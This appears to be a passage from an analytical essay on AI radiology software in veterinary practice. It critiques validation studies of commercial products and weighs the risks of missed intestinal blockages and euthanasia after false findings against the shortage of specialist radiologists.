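Joslyn and colleagues also object that nobody coded the radiologists' reports independently and transparently. SignalPET, which sells the software, paid for those reports and for publication, and its support included translating the reports into codes that matched its software. The paper they criticize states that the company had no role in the study's design, analysis or interpretation, but the translation affected how the radiologists scored against the software.

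One coding rule may have lowered the radiologists' measured sensitivity. Abnormalities counted even if they were clinically insignificant, so a radiologist who sensibly left one out of a report could be marked down for missing it. If this happened often, the radiologists' real sensitivity was higher than the study suggests, and the software trailed them by more.

A more serious problem is that Ndiaye and colleagues used a statistical test that treats all 16,434 judgements as independent, although they concern only 50 animals. A dog with a badly arthritic hip can produce several related findings, each judged by several people, so replacing that one dog could change many results. The differences between readers are therefore less certain than reported. Ndiaye and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between the software and the best radiologist, but a test on 50 animals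 could easily miss one.

Joslyn and colleagues suspect that the X-rays came from a teaching hospital, where staff probably take better images than those in a busy general practice. They also point out that SignalPET updates its software continuously without version numbers, so nobody can repeat the test on the same program. Ndiaye and colleagues reasonably expect later versions to be better, but a vet cannot check whether a particular update helped.

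Ndiaye and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The critics may have commercial interests of their own. They declare none in their commentary, but Hiemstra (2025) introduces Joslyn in *AI Radiology for Vets* as both a veterinary radiologist and a "Vedi entrepreneur".

The criticisms leave little support for the claim that the software matches a specialist. They weaken the finding that it missed more than most specialists did by less, because the software's vote and the coding rule would, if anything, have made the software look better.

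### Fifty-three dogs with confirmed diagnoses

Three of the critics also worked on a test with a much better reference standard. For *Pilot study* (2026), Ma, Faulkner and colleagues collected abdominal X-rays of 53 dogs from general practices. They confirmed the diagnoses with surgery, post-mortems, CT, ultrasound, cell samples or the dog's response to treatment. Between September and December 2024 they sent the X-rays to six commercial AI platforms, four from the US, one from France and one from South Korea, according to VIN News Service's *Veterinary AI radiology tools scrutinized in new study* (2026). The platforms rejected a few submissions, leaving 307 of a possible 318 results.

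The most worrying results were for blockages of the small intestine, which can kill a dog within days. The worst platform detected 23% of them and the best 69%, which match 3 and 9 dogs out of 13. If the group was that small, the best platform's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 91%.

One of the dogs had swallowed a river stone, which was clearly visible on both X-rays. Two platforms labeled the X-rays normal, and a third labeled them abnormal but didn't identify the blockage, according to Asteris' *Vet AI Radiology Accuracy* (2026). Asteris sells software that clinics use to send images to specialists, so it benefits when vets distrust AI.

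Overall, the platforms were 70% to 90% accurate at telling diseased dogs from disease-free ones. But 51 of the 53 dogs had disease, so a program that called every dog abnormal would have been 96% accurate. Ndiaye's sample had the opposite bias, favoring software that rarely flagged anything.

The study included only two disease-free dogs, so a platform that assessed both could only have a specificity of 0%, 50% or 100%. Two dogs are too few to estimate how often these products would report disease in a healthy dog. In sick dogs, the platforms often named the wrong problem. Depending on the platform, only 25% to 54% of the findings it reported were correct, and it detected 28% to 78% of the findings that were present.

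Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the six platforms appeared suitable for clinical use in its current form. That is reasonable for software working alone, but the study doesn't settle whether general practitioners would do better without it. To test that, researchers would have to ask general practitioners to read the same X-rays with and without AI. A platform that found 69% of blockages might still help them if they found only half on their own and could recognise its false alarms, but if they already found nine in ten, an AI report of no blockage could easily do more harm than good.

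Asteris' *What the 2026 JAVMA AI Study Means for Radiology Workflows* refers to two 2026 papers in the *Journal of the American Veterinary Medical Association*, which published Ma's paper, but identifies neither. The company's other article describes only Ma's paper, so the second may not exist.

### Poor technique and extra views

Dogs are harder to position than people, and a general practice may have to X-ray a frightened animal that won't lie straight. Companies could reasonably argue that their software failed because the images were bad. Ma's group examined this question in *Effect of Radiographic Technique in Abdominal Radiography*, an analysis presented at a European congress in September 2025 that also used 53 studies and six AI services.

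A specialist found technical errors, such as a rotated dog or poor exposure, in 37 of the studies and none in the other 16. The table compares the services' results on these two groups, and on studies with two versus three views of the abdomen. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The Matthews correlation combines all right and wrong answers into one score, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

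| X-ray studies | Number | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technical errors | 16 | 67% | 0.32 | 17% |
| Technical errors | 37 | 66% | 0.27 | 19% |
| Two views | 5 | 74% | 0.42 | 16% |
| Three views | 48 | 65% | 0.27 | 19% |

Technical errors in taking the X-rays made little difference to the services' performance, and Ma and colleagues say larger studies are needed to establish whether that difference is real. The services did poorly even on properly taken X-rays, so better technique alone would not have made them accurate.

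The result for extra views is stranger, because a third view should give a reader more information. According to Asteris, the lead researcher's explanation is that most systems read each image separately, so an extra image creates another chance for contradictory findings. A radiologist would use the third view to settle a doubt raised by the first two. But only five studies had two views, and those five dogs may have been easier to diagnose.

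The group also rotated the images by less than five degrees and resubmitted them. This is a useful test of consistency, since such a small change should not alter a diagnosis, but the congress abstract gives no separate results for it.

### One company's own figures

Ma's results are about two years old. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of a 2025 or 2026 version of these reporting products, so the newest figures come from companies. Appleby, who co-wrote the commentary on Ndiaye's study, told AAHA that vets have not agreed on who should carry out such tests or what they should measure.

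In January 2026, two months after Brundage searched for products to audit, Vetology (2026) released performance figures for at least 89 classifiers, each built to detect one finding, and invited independent studies. It now publishes the number of right and wrong answers for each classifier, usually from tests on more than 10,000 cases. Its figures for five findings in dogs show how much performance varies.

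| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of dogs with it | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 89.5% | 92.1% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 75.2% | 75.3% | 6.6% | 17.7% |
| Lung mass | 76.4% | 74.2% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Blocked or partly swollen small intestine | 69.6% | 76.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Airway changes (bronchial pattern) | 52.2% | 60.6% | 6.5% | 8.4% |

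Vetology's intestinal classifier dates from February 2026. Its sensitivity of 69.6% is close to that of the best platform in Ma's test, although Vetology used a different definition and far more dogs. The company's own figures give little reason to think newer software has solved this problem.

In 10,000 dogs like those in Vetology's database, 93 would have the intestinal finding. The classifier would detect 65 of them, miss 28 and falsely flag about 2,290 other dogs. Vetology reports a negative predictive value of 99.6%, which is high mainly because the finding is rare.

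A vet is more likely to suspect a blocked intestine when a dog keeps vomiting. Suppose 20 of 100 such dogs have a blockage, and the classifier performs as well as it did in Vetology's test. It would detect 14 of the blockages, miss 6, and raise about 18 false alarms. Of the 68 dogs it classified as clear, 6 would have a blockage, or about 1 in 11. Sending all 68 home because of the AI report would be a dangerous mistake.

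Running many classifiers on the same X-ray also increases the number of false alarms. Vetology lists 22 classifiers for the canine abdomen, and their false-alarm rates add up to an average of about five false flags for a dog with none of the 22 findings. Healthy dogs may trigger fewer, because the dogs in the company's tests could have had other diseases, and the finished report may leave some flags out. But software with these thresholds could hardly be used on its own to clear healthy dogs, the way ChestLink clears healthy people.

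Vetology measured its classifiers against specialists' labels, not confirmed diagnoses. The company reports that the specialists agreed with one another 90% of the time on heart failure but only 54% of the time on enlargement of the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers. The classifier's 84% sensitivity for an enlarged left atrium is therefore hard to interpret, because another specialist might have labelled many of the same dogs differently.

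Vetology has a commercial interest in these figures, and outsiders have not checked them. But a company trying only to advertise its product would probably not report that its classifier is right about 3% of the time when it flags a blocked intestine. The figures are more useful to a vet than a general claim of 95% accuracy because they show which findings need the most careful checking.

### Measuring a dog's heart

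The most favourable recent evidence is for a much narrower task, detecting heart enlargement on dogs' X-rays. Many older small dogs develop a leaky valve on the left side of the heart, which gradually enlarges the heart. Vets look for this enlargement to decide when to start pimobendan, a drug that delays symptoms. According to Texas A&M, treatment at the right time gives most dogs more than an extra year without symptoms.

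To measure the heart by hand, a vet marks its length and width on a chest X-ray, lays each line along the spine and counts how many vertebrae it covers. The vertebral heart size is the sum of the two counts, so 5.8 and 4.9 vertebrae give 10.7. Measuring against the spine lets vets compare dogs of different sizes, but vets place the marks slightly differently, and even experienced ones don't always get the same answer.

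RadAnalyzer, a phone app, finds the landmarks and calculates this measurement and a similar one for the left atrium. On more than 1,000 X-rays of dogs, its results closely matched those of a highly trained observer. The study appeared in *PLOS ONE* on 13 May 2026, according to *RadAnalyzer hits the VHS sweet spot*, a Tech4Pets newsletter article by a dog owner who uses the app. The owner also writes that the app differs from a trained person no more than two trained people differ from each other.

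This wasn't an independent test, because the app began as a student project at Texas A&M, and Sonya Gordon, who led the study, also helped shape the idea. But the vet can see where the app has placed its marks and move any that are wrong, so its output is far easier to check than a written report that the abdomen is normal.

Gordon says the app has "essentially zero measurement variability", meaning that it gives the same answer every time for the same image, but that answer could still be wrong. If the app always measured 0.4 vertebrae too high, it would report a heart that grew from 10.2 to 10.8 as growing from 10.6 to 11.2. The amount of growth would be correct, but a vet who started treatment once the heart reached a set size would start too early.

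A new X-ray of the same dog can also give a different measurement if the dog is lying differently or has taken a deeper breath. The app removes only the variation that comes from the person measuring. Ultrasound of the heart remains the best way to assess enlargement, but it requires equipment and training that many clinics lack. According to Gordon, the US has only about 400 veterinary cardiologists.

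## Which arguments carry over to animals and which do not

Nearly every argument about human radiology assumes that a specialist would read the image if the software didn't. In most veterinary clinics a general practitioner would read it instead, and that changes several of the arguments.

The workload argument is much weaker for animals. Normal-only autonomy appeals to hospitals because it saves radiologists' time, but a general vet who spends two minutes on a healthy dog's X-ray isn't using a specialist's time. The worry that specialists would lose their sense of what normal looks like is also weaker, since teleradiology specialists already see only the cases that other vets choose to send. General practitioners, however, could lose that sense if they stopped looking at images the software labels normal.

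In human medicine, the need for clinical context favours the radiologist, who can take account of the patient's history. In veterinary medicine, it favours the general practitioner, who has felt the animal's abdomen and questioned the owner, while a remote specialist knows only what that vet writes down. Context is therefore a reason to keep a vet involved, but not necessarily a specialist.

### Breeds, positioning and missing follow-up

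The argument that software fails on unfamiliar patients is stronger for animals. *Diagnostic Imaging of the Skeletal System*, a 2025 review, lists differences between species, wide anatomical variation, small datasets and inconsistent imaging methods as obstacles to training veterinary AI. Heinlein (2026), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making*, asks whether software trained mostly on dogs and cats could be reliable for livestock or exotic pets, and whether it would favour breeds popular in cities. *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography* suggests concentrating on cats, whose anatomy varies less than dogs' does.

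Breed matters less for some measurements. RadAnalyzer, the app that measures a dog's heart against its spine, performed about as well on Cavalier King Charles Spaniels as on other breeds, according to *Validation of deep learning enabled web based and smartphone optimized application RadAnalyzer*. Its heart measurement was within about 0.86 vertebrae of a trained observer's in 95% of cases, and the average difference was almost zero, but it tended to underestimate very enlarged hearts.

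Positioning and exposure also vary more in animals. *An AI-based algorithm for the automatic evaluation of image quality* notes that human medicine has guidelines on acceptable image quality, but its authors know of none for animals. Poor technique made little difference in the small comparison by Ma's group, though, so it can't yet explain why the software does badly.

Missing follow-up is a more serious problem. Hospitals can check software against their patients' later diagnoses, but a dog's owner may change vets, decline further tests or never learn why the dog died. Cohen and Gordon (2022), in *First, do no harm*, an article on the ethics of veterinary imaging AI, write that animals often receive little or no follow-up, which leaves fewer chances to catch a wrong diagnosis than in human medicine. A person who still feels ill after a normal report can also insist on another test, but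 a dog depends on its owner to notice that it is still ill.

Post-mortem examinations can find disease that imaging did not reveal. *Veterinary radiologic error rate* (2023) compared 1,099 post-mortem diagnoses with images taken while the animals were alive. Of the 440 major diagnoses, 176 (40%) did not match the imaging, but the radiologist had missed or misread only 17. The other 159 had explanations such as disease too small to see or the wrong type of scan. The specialists did well, but a vet who checks software only against specialists' reports would never discover most of these diseases.

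The argument from shared blind spots is also stronger when nobody checks for them. SignalRAY reads about 50,000 X-ray images a week, according to Ndiaye and colleagues. If it misread chest X-rays of one breed, it could repeat the mistake in every clinic that uses it. Ryan Appleby told AAHA that current veterinary systems lack monitoring after installation, so such a fault could last for years.

### When an error ends in euthanasia

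A person whose chest X-ray seems to show cancer that has spread will usually have more tests before treatment, and if the finding is false, those tests will probably reveal the error. A dog's owner may decline more tests because of the cost, and the vet may have to settle the matter in a single visit. If they choose euthanasia because of a false finding, nobody may ever learn of the error.

Cohen and Gordon propose a test for such cases called the "Euthanasia Principle". Before releasing or using a product, developers and vets should ask whether they have validated it well enough to defend an output that would justify euthanasia. They give the examples of lung nodules that look like spreading cancer, an aggressive bone lesion and a blocked intestine, any of which could lead to euthanasia or invasive treatment, depending on the outlook and the owner's finances. They do not report how often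 mistaken AI findings have led to euthanasia, and no one else seems to have measured it.

A test led by Pomerantz and described by Heinlein gives some idea of the risk. Vetology's software found lung nodules or masses in 31 of 56 dogs that had them and wrongly reported them in 2 of 32 normal dogs. Suppose vets X-ray 100 dogs with a tumour elsewhere in the body, and the cancer has spread to the lungs in 20. At those rates, the software would flag 11 of the 20 and 5 of the other 80, so nearly a third of the dogs it flagged would have clear lungs. Because the test included only 32 normal dogs, the number of false alarms among the 80 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17.

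A vet who trusted the flag might tell the owner that the cancer had spread and that treatment was no longer worthwhile. In the formula for expected harm, euthanasia makes the harm as large as it can be. It also rules out later correction, so somebody has to catch the error that day.

That doesn't mean the person who catches it must be a specialist. In the SignalRAY test, the software raised fewer false alarms than most of the specialists. A CT scan or a sample of cells from the nodule would be a better safeguard than another opinion on the same X-ray. If the owner can't afford either, a specialist reading may be the only check available. Petful, a pet-advice website, puts the price of a reading at $75 to $125. Specialists can also suggest other explanations for a nodule, which SignalRAY did not do when Ndiaye and colleagues tested it.

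Missing disease can also be cruel. If software misses cancer that has spread to the lungs, the dog may go through major surgery in the last weeks of its life. I think the euthanasia argument is the strongest reason to treat AI more cautiously in veterinary radiology than in human radiology, but it most clearly supports independent confirmation before an irreversible decision.

### The general practitioner as overseer

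The veterinary colleges and licensing boards rely on a vet to oversee the software, usually a general practitioner. Joslyn and colleagues argue that general practitioners may lack the radiology training to question or correct it, and may take its high specificity as a sign that it rarely misses anything. Dratsch's mammogram experiment in human radiology supports this concern. Inexperienced readers did worst when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even though they read medical images for a living.

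But the readers least able to correct AI's errors may also gain the most from it. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review of human studies, found that trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists generally improved more than experienced radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography* cites a study in which AI raised physicians' sensitivity for pneumonia from 53.2% to 82.2% and their specificity from 88.7% to 98.1%.

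*Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method* tested doctors with different levels of training and experience on human chest X-rays.

| Readers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists, low experience | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Non-radiologists, high experience | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| Radiologists, low experience | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| Radiologists, high experience | 80.7% | 88.6% |

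Every group gained about eight percentage points with AI, so the gaps between radiologists and non-radiologists stayed the same, although the researchers conclude that AI can narrow them. Experienced non-radiologists with AI did slightly better than experienced radiologists without it, which is a more useful comparison for a clinic that has no specialist.

General practitioners could hope for a similar gain only if the veterinary software were as good. The closest veterinary experiment is discouraging. Boissady, de La Comble and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence evaluating primary thoracic lesions has an overall lower error rate*, compared their own network with vets on 120 chest X-rays of dogs and cats, using 15 types of finding. The network alone had a lower error rate (10.7%) than vets working without it (16.8%) or with its help (17.2%).

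That resembles what Agarwal and colleagues found with human radiologists, but the comparison gave the network an advantage. Its developers had trained it on specialists' reports and used such reports as the reference standard, so it had learned to give the kind of answer that would count as correct. They also describe the human readers only as veterinarians, so it is unclear whether these readers were general practitioners.

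Nobody appears to have published the decisive comparison, in which general practitioners read the same X-rays alone and with a current commercial AI product, specialists read them too, and later surgery or follow-up establishes who was right. *Is radiography or ultrasonography superior at detecting intestinal obstructions in dogs* already used much of the necessary design. Three specialists rated X-rays of 20 dogs from "definitely not obstructed" to "definitely obstructed" and said whether each dog needed surgery. Surgeons then opened the abdomen within 24 hours of the imaging. General practitioners could answer the same questions with and without AI.

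Such a study should also record when vets change their minds. Heinlein, who works at an animal hospital in Texas, points out that researchers don't know how readily vets abandon their own judgement when the AI's reading differs from it.

### A vomiting dog, read four ways

A Labrador has been vomiting since the morning and may have swallowed its owner's missing sock. Cloth is hard to see on an X-ray, so the reader has to look for indirect signs, such as swollen loops of intestine.

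*Use of computed tomography (CT) for the diagnosis of mechanical gastrointestinal obstruction* describes what can happen when an obstruction in a dog is missed. An untreated blockage can reduce the blood supply to the bowel until part of its wall dies. Infection may then spread through the abdomen and kill the dog. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary surgery, or to euthanasia if the owner can't pay for the operation.

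The table extends the earlier example of 100 vomiting dogs, 20 of them with a blockage, and uses the same Vetology figures for the software. The figures for the general practitioner (70% sensitivity and 66% specificity) and the specialist (90% for both) are invented. The table also treats the vet's mistakes and the software's as unrelated.

| Who reads the X-rays | Blockages missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 |
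|---|---|---|
| General practitioner alone | 6 | 27 |
| General practitioner with AI, acting if either suspects a blockage | 2 | 39 |
| General practitioner with AI, acting only if both suspect one | 10 | 6 |
| AI alone | 6 | 18 |
| Specialist reads all of them | 2 | 8 |
| Specialist reads half, general practitioner the rest | 4 | 18 |

A general practitioner working alone knows about the sock, can feel the abdomen and can take another X-ray in the morning. But the X-ray may not show whether the intestine is blocked. A common method compares the width of the intestine with the size of a vertebra, and the same article on CT cites studies in which such measurements had a sensitivity of 54% to 91.7% and a specificity of 41.7% to 66%. A tired vet may decide that the dog has an upset stomach and send it home.

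When a general practitioner uses AI, the result depends on what the vet does when the two disagree. If the vet investigates whenever either the vet or the software flags a possible blockage, misses fall from six to two. Misses rise to ten if the vet ignores blockages that only the software flags and also drops correct suspicions when the software finds nothing. Investigating every suspicion produces 12 more false alarms than the vet would alone, but the vet can do an ultrasound, or keep the dog overnight and repeat the X-ray, before deciding whether to operate.

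**AI alone.** This arrangement can arise without anyone planning it, as when a vet busy with another emergency reads only the AI's report. Software that receives only the images has no information about the sock. In the table, the AI does no worse than the general practitioner, but a vet who reads only its report loses the chance to notice the six blockages it misses.

A specialist working by teleradiology can say that the X-ray is inconclusive and recommend an ultrasound. However, an urgent report may take two hours, and the specialist may not hear about the sock unless the vet mentions it. Kneissl (2026) points out in *Monitoring and reducing errors in veterinary radiology* that specialists also disagree about abdominal images. Ndiaye and colleagues show X-rays of a vomiting Golden Retriever with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Three specialists reported grainy material in the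 small intestine and three reported a possible mass near the spleen, but one specialist and the software mentioned neither.

The bigger obstacle is that the owner has to pay. If half of the owners refuse, the number of missed blockages doubles from two to four. General practitioners could do better than that by sending the specialist the most doubtful X-rays, but they would never send those of a dog they wrongly consider healthy.

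### Stricter oversight or wider use

People who want stricter oversight start from the fact that no regulator checks veterinary AI products before sale. Cohen and Gordon argue that the profession therefore has to protect animals, owners and vets itself, and that for now radiologists should take part in the final diagnosis whenever a vet uses AI. They suggest that the specialist colleges could set criteria for products, similar to the nutritional standards that pet foods state they meet. In AVMA's *Artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine*, Tod Drost, executive director of the American College of Veterinary Radiology, says that if the FDA oversees devices for people, something similar should protect pets, with a neutral third party checking new technology without stifling it.

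Cohen and Gordon accept that radiologists are too few to read every study, and would use AI to help them work faster. Software could check a dog's position before the X-ray leaves the clinic, move urgent cases forward and fill in parts of the report, which might also lower the price of each reading. The AVMA notes that Cohen co-owns a teleradiology company, which could benefit from a rule requiring more specialist readings.

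People who want wider use of AI in veterinary imaging argue from the shortage of specialists. Ndiaye and colleagues count fewer than 2,000 members in the American and European specialist colleges combined. They argue that AI which performs no worse than radiologists can make diagnosis more available, and that vets could leave simple findings entirely to it. Vetology's *Free AI Radiology Screening for Vet and Tech Schools* (2026) compares about 1,100 imaging specialists with more than 163 million dogs and cats in American homes, or one specialist for every 150,000 animals. Only about 520 of those specialists appear to be in the US, so the ratio may be closer to one for every 310,000.

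By a rough calculation, specialists are far from being able to read every study. The 2,300 clinics that use SignalRAY, almost 2% of clinics worldwide, each send it about 22 images a week. If every clinic took that many, the total would be about 2.5 million images a week. At 5.6 images per study, the average in Ndiaye's sample, 2,000 specialists would each have to read about 44 studies every working day, in addition to their CT, MRI and ultrasound work.

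The case for wider use of AI is most convincing when the task is narrow and urgent. *Comparison of artificial intelligence to the veterinary radiologist's diagnosis* (2022) tested software that looks for fluid in dogs' lungs caused by heart failure. It detected 42 of the 46 cases that a radiologist had diagnosed. Its positive results were right 56% of the time and its negative results 99% of the time. The researchers support using it for short-term decisions when no radiologist is available. A vet with a breathless dog has to act before the diagnosis is certain, and can watch how the dog responds to treatment.

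The World Health Organization's advice on tuberculosis uses a similar argument about scarcity. But veterinary products have had no comparable expert review, and a vet is usually present to read the image.

The position of VetCT, a company that provides specialist veterinary imaging, can support both sides. Labruyère, in *Position Statement*, calls the limited number of radiologists a huge opportunity for AI, but also writes that companies should not release tools for use in practice until they have fully validated them. The shortage shows that clinics need help, but not that a particular product provides it. Without regulation, nobody has been required to check the product, though that doesn't prove it is worse than a general practitioner.

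The two proposals would also affect different animals. If every AI reading needed a specialist's confirmation, owners who could pay would get a safer service, while those who couldn't would have only the general practitioner's unaided reading. Wider use would give more of those owners a second opinion, but from software that missed at least three in ten blocked intestines in Ma's test.
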